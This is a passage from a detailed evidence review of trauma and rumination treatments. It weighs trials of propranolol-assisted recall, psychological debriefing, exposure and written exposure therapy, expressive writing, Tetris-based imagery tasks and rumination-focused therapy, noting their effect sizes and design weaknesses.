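The review's headline effect of −1.42 is so much larger because it includes four trials of a talking procedure called Reconsolidation of Traumatic Memories. The patient imagines watching the trauma from outside, in black and white, then runs it quickly backwards to a safe starting point. These trials, which had 157 people in all, found an effect of −3.64. If that were accurate, the average treated patient would have fewer symptoms than 99.9% of the comparison group, and the procedure would be one of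 the most effective treatments in psychiatry.

A more likely explanation is that the trials' design inflated the benefit. They compared the procedure with a waiting list and measured symptoms only two weeks later. People on a waiting list know that they aren't getting treatment yet, so they have no reason to expect to feel better, and nobody sits with them while they describe what happened. In Roullet's trial, patients improved by 1.41 standard deviations with a placebo, some attention and a few minutes of recall. If the French team had compared propranolol with a waiting list whose symptoms stayed the same, the drug would have looked very effective. Astill Wright and colleagues also criticise the four trials for how they chose their participants, mostly veterans, and for having too few people in the comparison groups. The procedure may well help, but we can't tell from these trials how much.

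Other attempts to combine drugs with revisiting a trauma have produced mixed results. Meister, Dietrich and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD*, reviewed 13 placebo-controlled trials, including Brunet's and Roullet's. The drug group did better in four, no differently in seven and worse in two. Dexamethasone helped in a trial of 54 veterans, but in another of 27, those who took it improved less and 77% of them dropped out, compared with 29% on placebo. Hydrocortisone seemed to help in a trial of 24 people, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared scores after treatment without adjusting for how ill people had been before.

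### Trials under way

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital are testing whether propranolol works better if the reminder contains a surprise. Some laboratory researchers attribute failed experiments to the lack of one. The trial, NCT05853627, has no results yet. Decentrialz's *Mismatch vs. Standard Intervention During Memory Reconsolidation Blockade With Propranolol* listed it as recruiting in May 2026, with 80 participants planned.

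In France, the VIOFEM trial will compare six sessions of recall with propranolol against eight sessions of prolonged exposure, an established trauma-focused therapy, in 76 women who have PTSD after rape or other violence. CTIS's *Women victims of violences*, an entry in the European Union's trial register, lists the trial as approved on 24 June 2026, with recruitment still pending. The trial could show whether the shorter treatment is a reasonable alternative, but not whether the propranolol adds any benefit, because no group will recall the trauma with a placebo. A Belgian trial with 68 planned participants makes the same comparison, and CTIS's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the reconsolidation therapy in a clinical population* lists it as recruiting.

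A much larger French study began after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and 2016. Brunet, Ayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Paris MEM*, planned to follow as many as 400 people for a year, but let patients choose between propranolol with recall and the usual treatment. People who choose a new treatment may have higher hopes for it, so even a large difference between the groups would be hard to interpret.

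### What the trials measured and left out

Almost all of these trials measured PTSD symptoms, and some also measured depression, anxiety or physical reactions to a reminder. Bertolini and colleagues found that none of the 13 prevention trials they reviewed measured how far symptoms limited people's daily lives, and neither did any of the eight in the 2024 review. Newer studies are somewhat broader. VIOFEM will record quality of life and suicidal thoughts, and Paris MEM included a questionnaire on social functioning.

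None of the trials described here tested whether blunting memories causes the harms that ethicists feared. To find out whether propranolol affects testimony, for example, researchers could check patients' accounts of an event, given before and after treatment, against a police report or video. Paris MEM would be poorly suited to this comparison because it excluded anyone involved in a lawsuit over their trauma.

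Moral feeling is harder to study because the current scales count strong guilt and shame as symptoms. That makes sense for a rape survivor who blames herself. But if a driver who had killed someone while looking at his phone took a drug and stopped feeling guilty, his score would improve too. Researchers would have to ask separately whether he still thought he had done wrong and whether he wanted to make amends.

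The scales also don't measure whether someone has learned from what happened. If the woman starts driving through the junction again, her avoidance score improves whether or not she slows down there.

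## Trials of psychological debriefing

Unlike the early drugs, debriefing is meant to stir up painful feelings in the first days after a trauma, in the hope that they will trouble people less later. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, published the best-known version in 1983, for ambulance crews who had been through something terrible at work.

### From ambulance crews to single victims

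Suppose a crew has failed to revive a child. In the seven-stage version of Mitchell's method, the leader first explains the purpose of the meeting. Each member describes what happened, then the first thoughts they had at the scene. Next they discuss their emotions in detail, which is the main part of the session. They then describe any symptoms, such as nightmares, and the leader explains that these are normal and suggests ways of coping. The meeting ends with questions and information about where to get more help. Bisson (2000) notes in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* that the 1983 version had six stages and asked people to describe what they had seen, heard and smelled.

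A mental health professional and a trained colleague from the participants' line of work usually run the session. It typically lasts one to three hours and takes place one to three days after the event, according to *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023), a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work.

The method soon spread beyond emergency crews. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists jurors, train drivers and the families of children having bone marrow transplants among the recipients. Some British police forces made it compulsory, as did banks in Britain and Australia. Employers hoped it would prevent PTSD and perhaps lawsuits.

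Clinicians also began debriefing people one at a time, after burns, miscarriages, assaults and road accidents. This changed the procedure, because a burn patient alone with a leader has only the leader's word that his reactions are normal, whereas a paramedic in a group hears that her colleagues couldn't sleep either.

People who took part in debriefing generally liked it. *Emergency Psychiatry* describes research in which 77% to 96% of participants said that debriefing had reduced their symptoms. But symptoms usually fall even without debriefing, and people who have been debriefed may well attribute the improvement to it, so researchers needed trials in which some people were not debriefed.

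### Two trials that pointed to harm

Jonathan Bisson had used debriefing as a psychiatrist in the British Army and wanted to know whether it worked. In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to a debriefing, alone or as a couple, or to no intervention. Thirteen months later, interviewers who didn't know which patients had been debriefed found PTSD in 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) and 4 of the others (9%).

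By chance, the debriefed group had worse burns and had scored higher on the distress questionnaires before the debriefing began. Both differences were associated with a poorer outcome. In his thesis, Bisson reports that initial depression and burn size predicted later symptoms, and that adding debriefing did not significantly improve the prediction. However, Rose and colleagues report that adjusting for initial distress made no difference to the trial's result. Both findings can be true if burn size accounts for most of the difference in outcomes between the groups. The thesis doesn't rule out harm from debriefing, because Bisson's method adds predictors one at a time and can leave out a real cause that overlaps with one already included.

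The other worrying trial, at a hospital in Oxford, involved people much more like the woman in the car crash, though their injuries were bad enough for the hospital to admit them. Most of the debriefed patients had their session within a day or two of the accident. For about an hour, a research worker went over the accident with them in detail, encouraged them to express their feelings and told them that talking was better than suppressing their thoughts. The control group had no session.

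*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) followed up 61 of the original 106 patients three years later. Overall, intrusive memories and avoidance did not differ significantly between the debriefed and non-debriefed groups. Among patients whose symptoms had been strong at the start, those who had not been debriefed had recovered and were doing about as well as patients whose symptoms had been mild all along. Those who had been debriefed still had symptoms. This difference had already appeared at four months.

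This is the most disturbing result in the debriefing literature, because these are the patients a hospital would most want to help, but it depends on data from about 17 people. Those who were debriefed had more serious injuries than those who were not, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in outcomes became only marginally significant in some analyses.

The debriefed group was also in more pain at three years, and had more physical and financial problems. Six of the 30 described major chronic health problems, compared with one of the 31 controls. Distress can make pain worse, so debriefing might have contributed, but these problems look more like the results of a bad injury than of an hour's debriefing. The debriefed patients had worse injuries to their arms and legs. Mayou and his colleagues adjusted for that too, and the difference in pain remained. But a severity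 score is a rough measure of an injury, so adjusting for it may leave much of the imbalance between the groups.

### What the Cochrane review found

Rose and colleagues found 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing, nine of which were similar and complete enough to pool. Most of the 15 scored poorly for quality. Positive values in this table mean that debriefed people had more PTSD symptoms than people who were not debriefed.

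| Time of follow-up | Trials | People | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 months | 5 | 356 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6 to 13 months | 3 | 265 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 1 | 61 | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

The first interval should be −0.10 to 0.32, which includes no difference. The review's abstract omits the minus sign, and Cochrane's online summary repeats the error, which would imply that debriefing reliably made people worse within a few months. The review's data tables give the lower limit as −0.10. This fits the estimate of 0.11, because the interval should extend equally far on either side and the upper limit is 0.21 above it.

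The result for 6 to 13 months suggests harm, mostly because of the burns trial. The pooled difference of 0.26 means that the average debriefed person had more symptoms than about 60% of the control group. The difference was 0.55 in the burns trial, 0.06 in the trial of crime victims, and 0.09 in the trial of people treated at a hospital trauma clinic. Without the burns trial, the pooled difference would be about 0.07, with an interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.38.

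Debriefed people were also more depressed at 6 to 13 months, by 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58). This result comes from both the crime victims trial and the burns trial, so it depends a little less on the imbalance in burns, but it too is no longer significant without the burns trial.

The review reports an odds ratio of 2.51 (1.24 to 5.09) for PTSD diagnoses after a year, again from the burns trial alone. This ratio compares the two groups' odds of PTSD, which are the number of people with PTSD divided by the number without it. The reviewers count 36 cases among 77 debriefed patients and 14 among 56 controls, while the original paper reports 16 and four. The extra cases match the 20 and 10 patients who dropped out, so the reviewers seem to have assumed that everyone who left had PTSD. This makes debriefing look less harmful, since the published percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, but it also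 means that 30 of the 50 people counted as cases had an unknown condition at 13 months.

Dropout is a wider problem in these trials. In the four trials with usable figures, 25% of debriefed people dropped out, compared with 15% of controls. The debriefed group would look worse than it was if people dropped out because they had recovered and saw less reason to stay in touch, but better than it was if they dropped out because the session had upset them.

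The evidence that single-session debriefing doesn't help individuals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harms them. At 1 to 4 months, even the most favourable end of the interval is a benefit of 0.10, half of what researchers usually call small. Serious harm to people who are already very distressed is a real possibility, but the evidence for it comes from small groups and imperfectly balanced trials. Rose and her co-authors concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. That conclusion doesn't require proof of harm, because an employer who makes people relive a traumatic event should have good evidence that it will help them.

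### How a debriefing might make someone worse

One explanation is that a single session ends too soon. In exposure therapy, patients return to the memory repeatedly, and their distress usually rises before it falls. After a debriefing, someone may go home still frightened from recalling the worst part, with no second session in which the fear could subside. Most patients in the French propranolol trial improved after sessions of a few minutes that also seemed to end too soon, but they had six of them, years after the event.

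The session may also cause the symptoms its leader warns about. If the leader lists nightmares, irritability and jumpiness, people may watch for them and mistake an ordinary bad night for the start of an illness.

Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tested the parts of Mitchell's method separately. They randomly assigned 236 people in Amsterdam who had been in an assault or accident about two weeks earlier to emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or no debriefing. Emotional debriefing included the stage in which people relive their feelings but left out the discussion of symptoms and the teaching. Educational debriefing covered symptoms and coping but skipped the feelings.

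Symptoms fell in all three groups, and neither kind of debriefing made a significant difference. At six months, the average PTSD scores were 10.2 after emotional debriefing, 9.3 after educational debriefing and 9.6 with no debriefing, out of a possible 68. Only eight people had PTSD by then, so the trial could easily have missed an effect on diagnoses.

The exception was the 59 people across the three groups who were already highly aroused, meaning that they had at least two symptoms such as poor sleep or constant watchfulness. Among them, those who received emotional debriefing had more PTSD symptoms six weeks later than those who were not debriefed, but by six months the difference was no longer significant. The researchers also divided people by intrusive memories and by avoidance, and measured everyone three times, so one of these comparisons could have shown harm by chance. Still, the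 finding resembles the Oxford result. It also counts against the idea that warnings about symptoms cause the harm, because educational debriefing, which consisted largely of such warnings, had no comparable effect.

Sijbrandij and her co-authors suggest that expressing strong emotion may raise arousal so much in these people that it disrupts how the brain stores the memory. A related idea is that a fresh surge of adrenaline during consolidation makes the memory stronger. Both ideas fit the timing poorly, because the Amsterdam sessions took place two weeks after the event, long after the fast phase of consolidation. Recalling the trauma may have reopened the memory and strengthened it, but nobody measured this.

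In a trial of 77 robbery victims that Rose and colleagues describe, people debriefed within ten hours had far fewer symptoms two weeks later than those debriefed after 48 hours or more. This is the reverse of what we would expect if consolidation were the main problem, since the earliest debriefings should then do the most harm. The trial had no group without debriefing, so early debriefing may have helped, late debriefing may have harmed, or both.

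Debriefing may also interfere with what people would otherwise have done. Mayou and colleagues suspect that advice to talk about the accident led some patients to ruminate on it when they would have put it behind them. Rose's team add that someone ashamed of what she did may relive the event without mentioning the shameful part, so nobody can offer her another way to see it. They therefore suggest that letting people tell the story in their own way may be safer than insisting on taking them through it. No trial has tested either idea directly, but both are reasons for a chatbot not to press the woman for details she hasn't offered.

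### Debriefing work teams

Supporters of Mitchell's method reply that the two worrying trials tested something else. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* sets out their argument that the participants were injured members of the public rather than teams of workers, that some sessions lasted less than an hour, and that many of the leaders had little training. Mayou and his co-authors acknowledge that their session was shorter and less structured than Mitchell's, and that its participants, unlike rescue workers, were unprepared for highly stressful experiences.

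These points are fair, and Rose's team explicitly declined to judge group debriefing. The further complaint that the leaders probed for too much detail is less convincing, because Mitchell's own 1983 version included asking people what they had smelled.

A trial of 1,050 American soldiers on a peacekeeping mission comes closest to the test that Mitchell's supporters want. Researchers divided 19 platoons into 62 groups and randomly assigned each group to debriefing, a class on stress or no intervention. Trained professionals followed Mitchell's method, and the researchers recorded the sessions to check that they did. According to Rose and colleagues, who received the results from the researchers before publication, the groups did not differ on any outcome over the following nine months. Perhaps too few of the soldiers had seen anything terrible for debriefing to make much difference.

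In 2014 Michelle Tuckey and Jill Scott reported a smaller trial with 67 volunteer firefighters, the kind of people Mitchell had in mind. Debriefing had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress. But the debriefed firefighters drank less alcohol afterwards than those who were only screened, and reported a better quality of life than those who attended a class on stress. Because the trial was small and measured several outcomes, these benefits need to be replicated, but they are a reason not to judge group debriefing on PTSD symptoms alone.

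In *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, 64 students watched a distressing video of paramedics at a road accident. Half then had a group debriefing, while the others had tea and biscuits and chatted among themselves. A month later, the two groups did not differ in distress or trauma symptoms. Students watching a video are a limited stand-in for a rescue team, but the comparison is useful because employers choose between a formal session and whatever colleagues would do for each other anyway.

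*Revisiting the debriefing debate* combined 21 studies of workers, including some without random assignment or any control group. The authors reasonably argued for including these because traumas at work are unpredictable and researchers can rarely organise a good trial in time. Studies with no control group should, if anything, have made debriefing look more effective, since most people's symptoms fall anyway. Even so, the meta-analysis found no consistent evidence that debriefing reduces PTSD symptoms. Many of the studies were so poorly reported that the authors couldn't make several of their planned comparisons between different kinds of debriefing.

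Debriefing work teams as a group looks safer than debriefing injured people one at a time, but it hasn't been shown to prevent PTSD. An ambulance service might still hold voluntary meetings so that colleagues can support one another and notice who is struggling. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets national treatment guidelines, advises against offering debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

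### Helping everyone, or screening first

If one session is too short to help, several might do better. Cochrane's *Multiple session early psychological interventions for prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* reviewed 27 trials with 3,963 people. The programmes began within three months of a trauma and took people regardless of their symptoms. Three to six months later, people in the programmes were less likely to have PTSD (risk ratio 0.62, 0.41 to 0.93, across five trials).

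However, the same review found almost no difference in how severe people's symptoms were at that point (−0.10, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.02) across 15 trials. It also found no sign of a benefit immediately after the programmes ended. The reviewers concluded that nobody should yet recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to a trauma. None of the trials reported on adverse effects, which is surprising after what had happened with debriefing.

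Another drawback of treating everyone is that most people don't need treatment. A programme could work well for the minority who would otherwise have lasting PTSD and still show very little average benefit. The rest would spend several sessions on distress they would have got over anyway.

The alternative is called "screen and treat". Everyone gets practical help at first, such as a lift home and someone to ring the insurer. A few weeks later, a clinic asks them about their symptoms and offers treatment to those who are still unwell. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Early psychological intervention following recent trauma*, reviewed 61 trials of early treatments lasting more than one session. Several treatments had a clinically important advantage over usual care for people with symptoms, but none did for people whom researchers had not screened for symptoms. The benefit was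 greatest for those who already had PTSD or acute stress disorder, a similar diagnosis that doctors can make in the first month after a trauma.

The evidence was strongest for trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people work through the memory and their beliefs about it. A brief form of EMDR, in which a patient recalls the trauma while her eyes follow a moving object, such as the therapist's finger, also helped. But so did cognitive therapy that didn't require people to relive the memory.

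Screening a few weeks after a trauma still picks up some people who would recover unaided. A more serious problem is that the trials began with people whom researchers had already found and who had agreed to take part. Outside a trial, a clinic has to reach people first, and avoidance is one of the symptoms it screens for. Someone who can't bear to think about a car crash may be the least likely to open a questionnaire about it.

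## Trials of treatments that revisit, interrupt or redirect painful thoughts

Suppose the woman does answer the clinic's questionnaire. Three months after the crash, she still has nightmares, avoids the junction and jumps at car horns, and a clinician diagnoses PTSD. The standard advice is trauma-focused therapy, in which she deliberately revisits her memories of the crash.

### Prolonged exposure

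One of the best-studied treatments of this kind is prolonged exposure, which *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes as ten weekly sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. *Nature and Treatment of Comorbid Alcohol Problems and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* lists its four elements as teaching, imagining the trauma, approaching avoided situations in real life, and discussion. The therapist first explains common reactions to trauma and how avoidance keeps them going. In later sessions, a woman who was in a car crash, for example, closes her eyes and describes it aloud in the present tense, often for 30 to 45 minutes, starting again if she reaches the end. She and the therapist then discuss what she noticed. After months of believing she had time to swerve, she may realise on the fourth telling that she had about a second.

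At home she listens to a recording of the session and works through a list of things she has been avoiding, from the easiest to the hardest. She might sit in a parked car in the second week and drive through the junction in the eighth.

The usual explanation for the benefit of exposure therapy is extinction, in which a crash survivor, for example, learns that remembering the crash isn't dangerous. Reconsolidation may also play a part, according to de Kleine, Rothbaum and van Minnen (2013) in *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD*, though it's unclear how the two processes fit together. They also report that studies disagree about whether patients whose fear falls during a session do better in the end. If patients can improve without their fear falling during a session, that weakens one explanation for why debriefing might do harm, which is that people go home still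 frightened.

In 2007 Paula Schnurr and colleagues tested whether revisiting a trauma adds anything to seeing an attentive therapist. They randomly assigned 284 women who were serving or had served in the US military to ten sessions of either prolonged exposure, in which patients revisit the trauma, or present-centred therapy, in which they work on current problems instead. After treatment, 41% of the exposure group no longer had PTSD, compared with 28% of the present-centred group. Revisiting the trauma therefore led to about 13 more recoveries per 100 women. The exposure group was also more likely to drop out (38% against 21%).

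*Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* describes a larger trial, with 916 veterans. Cognitive processing therapy focuses on beliefs about the trauma, such as that it was the patient's own fault. Patients who received it in this trial also wrote two accounts of what had happened, as *Symptom benchmarks of improved quality of life among military veterans with PTSD* explains, but spent most sessions learning to question those beliefs. Symptoms fell about 2.4 points more with prolonged exposure, on a clinician's interview with a maximum score of 80, which is too small a difference for most patients to notice. About 56% of the exposure group and 47% of the cognitive processing group dropped out.

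Some patients stop early because they are better. In one trial that de Kleine and colleagues review, about 40% of patients had recovered well enough to finish before the eighth session. But half of patients drop out of the treatment, so a shorter one could still be useful.

### Five sessions of writing

In written exposure therapy, which Denise Sloan and Brian Marx developed, the patient writes about the trauma by hand for 30 minutes in each of five sessions and has no homework. The first session is longer because the therapist begins by explaining PTSD and the reason for writing. The patient then describes the whole event, including what she saw, thought and felt, in as much detail as she can. In later sessions she concentrates on the worst part of the same event, and towards the end of treatment she also describes how it has changed her life. The therapist asks briefly how the writing went,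 and reads each account before the next session to check that the patient isn't avoiding the worst moments.

In 2018 Sloan, Marx and colleagues compared this with 12 sessions of cognitive processing therapy in 126 adults with PTSD. Their non-inferiority trial tested whether the shorter treatment was worse by more than a margin that would matter to patients, which they set at 10 points on the 80-point interview. The treatments differed most 24 weeks after the first session, when the writing group was 4.3 points worse off. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points better to 9.99 points worse, so the writing treatment met the criterion by 0.01 points. Only 4 of the 63 people assigned to writing dropped out, compared with 25 of the 63 in the longer treatment. A patient might reasonably accept a slightly smaller average benefit in exchange for seven fewer sessions and a much better chance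 of finishing.

Later trials have supported this result. *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 169 military service members. Writing was again no worse than cognitive processing therapy by more than the allowed margin, and about 24% of the writing group dropped out, compared with 45% of the other group. In 2023 the team reported a similar result in 178 veterans when they compared writing with prolonged exposure, with dropout rates of 13% for writing and 36% for prolonged exposure.

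A non-inferiority trial can't show on its own that either treatment works, because two ineffective treatments would also have similar results. Sloan's team had partly dealt with this problem in a 2012 trial of 46 people with PTSD after road accidents. People who did the writing improved far more than people on a waiting list, though almost any treatment looks effective in that comparison. It would help if researchers outside the team that developed the treatment ran more of the trials.

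### Expressive writing by people without a disorder

Writing about a bad experience is also popular self-help advice, but the evidence that it helps is much weaker. In 1986 James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall published an experiment in which students wrote for 15 minutes on four days in a row, some about the most upsetting experience of their lives and others about trivial subjects. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 experiments on expressive writing, as this method is known, found an average correlation of 0.075 between writing and better outcomes, or a standardised mean difference of about 0.15. The average writer did better than about 56% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no benefit.

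Later reviews disagree about whether writing has a lasting effect on mood, though their results differ little in practical terms. In 2018 Maren Reinhold and colleagues pooled 39 trials and found no lasting effect on symptoms of depression. A 2023 meta-analysis of 31 studies with longer follow-ups found a lasting effect on depression, anxiety and stress, but the effect size was only 0.12.

Expressive writing probably helps less than written exposure partly because people without a disorder have less to gain. They can also change the subject when it becomes painful, with no therapist to notice. The writing may also harm some people. In 2013 David Sbarra and colleagues had 90 recently separated adults write about either the separation or neutral matters. Among those who tended to ruminate, those who wrote about the separation were doing worse up to nine months later than those who wrote about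 neutral matters. A chatbot that invites everyone to "write it all out" would help most people very little, and might make things worse for those who already can't stop thinking about what happened.

### Recalling the worst moment, then playing Tetris

Exposure requires patients to keep the memory in mind. Emily Holmes and her colleagues have developed a procedure in which patients recall it only briefly, then do a task that uses their visual imagination.

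*A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* (Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a treatment that uses the computer game Tetris. The person lists her intrusive memories, using only a few words for what she sees in each, such as "headlights coming towards me". She picks one and then plays Tetris for 20 minutes, fitting falling blocks into complete rows. Before she moves each coming block, she has to practise mental rotation, which means imagining how the block would look if she turned it. She also switches off the setting that shows where a block will land, so that she has to do more of the imagining herself. She can repeat the procedure later for another memory.

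The theory is that intrusive memories are mostly images, and that picturing Tetris blocks competes for the mental capacity needed to store them. A word game therefore shouldn't work as well, and in some laboratory studies a pub quiz increased intrusions. Tetris may also need to follow a reminder of the event. *Computer Game Play Reduces Intrusive Memories of Experimental Trauma via Reconsolidation-Update Mechanisms* reports that a reminder followed by Tetris reduced intrusive memories of a distressing film that people had watched the day before, but neither the reminder nor the game did so alone.

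Iyadurai, Blackwell and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention*, tried the procedure on people much like the woman in the car. They recruited 71 patients at an Oxford emergency department within six hours of a road accident. About half briefly described their worst moments and played Tetris. The others spent the same time listing what they had done since they arrived. Over the next week, the Tetris group recorded an average of 8.7 intrusive memories and the other group 23.3. A few people with very many memories pushed up these averages, but the difference was still medium-sized (an effect size of 0.67) after the researchers adjusted for them.

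A month later the groups no longer differed on any measure of symptoms, though the week of relief may still have been worthwhile. Symptoms fitted PTSD in 12.9% of the Tetris group and 9.7% of the others. The trial was too small to settle whether Tetris prevents PTSD, and the researchers didn't repeat the diary.

Later trials had participants keep diaries for longer, and the trials in health workers began weeks or months after the trauma. The counts below come from the individual trials and from *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026).

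| People | Number | Comparison | Week counted | Intrusive memories: Tetris | Intrusive memories: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-accident patients, UK | 71 | Listing activities | 1 | 8.7 (mean) | 23.3 (mean) |
| Women after emergency caesareans, Switzerland | 56 | Usual care | 1 | 4.8 (mean) | 9.2 (mean) |
| Emergency patients, Sweden | 41 | Podcast | 5 | 0.3 (mean) | 2.9 (mean) |
| Intensive-care staff, UK | 86 | Usual care | 4 | 1 (median) | 10 (median) |
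| Health workers, Sweden | 144 | Philosophy podcast | 5 | 1 (median) | 5 (median) |
| Health workers, UK | 99 | Mozart or usual care | 4 | 0.5 (median) | 5 (median in both) |

Allahim and colleagues pooled the first five of these trials and estimated that Tetris prevented an average of about seven intrusive memories per person a week (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.8). They rated the certainty of this estimate as moderate. Individual benefits will differ from the average, since someone who has three intrusive memories a week could have at most three fewer.

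The newest trial in the table is in some ways the best. In *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues (2026) guided health workers through a first session of Tetris online, then let them play on their own. A second group listened to Mozart for the same length of time. Neither group knew which task the researchers expected to work, and the Mozart group had more faith in its task beforehand, so hope alone is unlikely to explain the Tetris group's better results. Symptoms of PTSD also fell more in the Tetris group and were still lower after 24 weeks.

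But 14 of the 40 people assigned to Tetris kept no diary in week 4, compared with 8 of 39 in the Mozart group and 1 of 20 in usual care. If all 14 had kept having frequent intrusive memories, the median for the whole Tetris group would have been about 5 instead of 0.5. That assumption is harsh, and it would make the Mozart group look worse too, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing diaries. The paper also reports that 28 people in the Tetris group (70%) were free of intrusive memories by week 24, although only 25 provided data for that week. The 70% is a probability from a statistical model, which the researchers seem to have applied to all 40. The company that makes the software sponsored the trial and employed several of the researchers.

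### Where Tetris has failed

Deforges, Sandoz and colleagues (2023), in *Single-session visuospatial task procedure to prevent childbirth-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, had midwives and nurses give women Tetris to play within six hours of an unplanned caesarean. With 146 women, this was the largest of the trials. The women were still in hospital, so the researchers relied on the surroundings to remind them of the birth. Six weeks later, the Tetris group reported fewer symptoms, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It was significant at six months (p = 0.041). However, clinicians who interviewed the women without knowing who had played found no difference at either time. The researchers conclude that the procedure can prevent symptoms, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

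A German trial by Kehyayan and colleagues, which Allahim's team reviewed, is more discouraging for people with long-standing PTSD. Its 38 patients had lived with their traumas for almost 14 years on average. Each patient played Tetris after recalling one memory, read an encyclopaedia article about postage stamps after recalling another, and left a third alone. Intrusions fell by 5% for the memory followed by Tetris and by 12% for the one left alone. They didn't fall much for any of the three memories, which counts against the suggestion that the benefit spread from one memory to the others.

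Laboratory results are mixed too. Van Schie, Kessler and Engelhard (2026), in *Effects on intrusive memories of playing Tetris*, showed 90 students a violent film clip and found that ten minutes of Tetris made no difference to intrusions in the following week. Students who held the worst image in mind while they played found it less vivid and less unpleasant immediately afterwards, so this is another case in which a memory felt less bad but did not return less often. The researchers finished collecting the data in early 2017, nine years before the paper appeared, so there may well be other negative results that remain unpublished.

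### Keeping the facts

The procedure is meant to stop a memory from intruding while leaving the person able to recall it when she wants to. *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film* (Lau-Zhu, Henson and Holmes, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this. Everyone watched a distressing film and, half an hour later, saw reminders of it. Some then played Tetris while the rest sat quietly. The players had fewer intrusive memories, but they did as well as the others at describing the film or recognising parts of it.

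This is close to what the woman wants, since she could stop reliving the headlights and still tell her insurer which lane she was in. It would also ease much of the worry about witnesses who blunt their memories. But these people had only watched a film, and the patient trials described here measured intrusions and symptoms without testing what patients could recall.

The procedure also doesn't seem to need a full account of the trauma. When Beckenstrom and colleagues looked at individual sessions, a memory was more likely to be gone the next day if the person had recalled it less vividly. Weaker memories may be easier to get rid of, but the finding doesn't support pressing someone for details before the game starts.

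### Brooding, reflection, and asking how

One woman in the Oxford trial said Tetris had occupied her when she would otherwise have "sat brooding". For some people, brooding is the main problem. They ask themselves the same few questions for hours, and these trouble them more than images do.

In 2003 Wendy Treynor, Richard Gonzalez and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema removed the items that described symptoms of depression from a standard questionnaire on rumination, and found that the rest fell into two groups, brooding and reflection. Brooding is passively comparing your situation with how it ought to be, as in "What am I doing to deserve this?" Reflection is deliberately turning inward to understand a problem, for instance by writing down your thoughts and analysing them. Among more than 1,000 adults, both were associated with more depression at the time. A year later, those who brooded more had become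 more depressed, while those who reflected more were less depressed. The researchers only observed these habits, so other differences between people may explain the result. But it suggests how the analytical rumination hypothesis and its clinical critics could each be partly right.

Edward Watkins argued in a 2008 review that whether revisiting a painful event helps depends largely on how abstract the thinking is. Asking "Why does this always happen to me?" may lead the woman to judge her whole life, and no answer will settle the question. She could more easily answer "How did it happen, moment by moment, and what would I do next time?", perhaps by deciding to leave a longer gap. In 2005, Watkins and Michelle Moulds had found that depressed people solved social problems better after a few minutes of concrete thinking about themselves than after abstract thinking. Some "why" questions are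 still useful, such as asking a mechanic why the brakes squealed.

### Rumination-focused therapy

Rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy treats rumination as a habit. The patient first keeps a record of when it starts, what sets it off and what she does next. She might find that it starts when she gets into bed. She and the therapist then make a plan, such as "if I notice myself asking why, I will ask how", and she practises it until it comes easily. She also practises becoming absorbed in activities and treating herself more kindly. The therapist spends little time arguing about whether her gloomy thoughts are true.

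In 2011 Watkins and colleagues tested up to 12 sessions of this therapy in 42 people who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants. Of those who had the therapy alongside their usual treatment, 62% recovered, compared with 21% of those who had usual treatment alone. The difference is large, but the comparison group saw no extra therapist, so part of the benefit could have come from the added attention.

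In 2020, Morten Hvenegaard and colleagues published a Danish trial comparing rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy with the ordinary kind, both given in groups, in 131 depressed outpatients. Patients in the rumination-focused groups had fewer symptoms at the end of treatment (a difference of 0.38), but six months later the two groups did not clearly differ. The rumination-focused therapy may work faster than the standard treatment but no better in the long run.

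The therapy may also help prevent depression. Maurice Topper and colleagues tested it in 2017 with 251 young people who worried and ruminated a lot. Over the following year, about 15% of those who received it, in a group or online, had depression, compared with 32% of those on a waiting list. A later British trial compared a guided online version with usual care in 235 university students. The risk of depression was about a third lower in the therapy group, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no benefit.

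### Distraction for an evening

Distraction takes no training. In a 1993 experiment, Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow asked students to spend eight minutes either ruminating, by thinking about their feelings and why they had them, or picturing things such as a boat crossing the Atlantic. Among students who were already depressed, ruminating worsened their mood and distraction improved it. In 1995, Sonja Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema reported that unhappy students solved other people's social dilemmas as well as happy students did after the same sort of distraction, but did worse than them after ruminating. A break can therefore help someone think about a problem, provided they go back to it.

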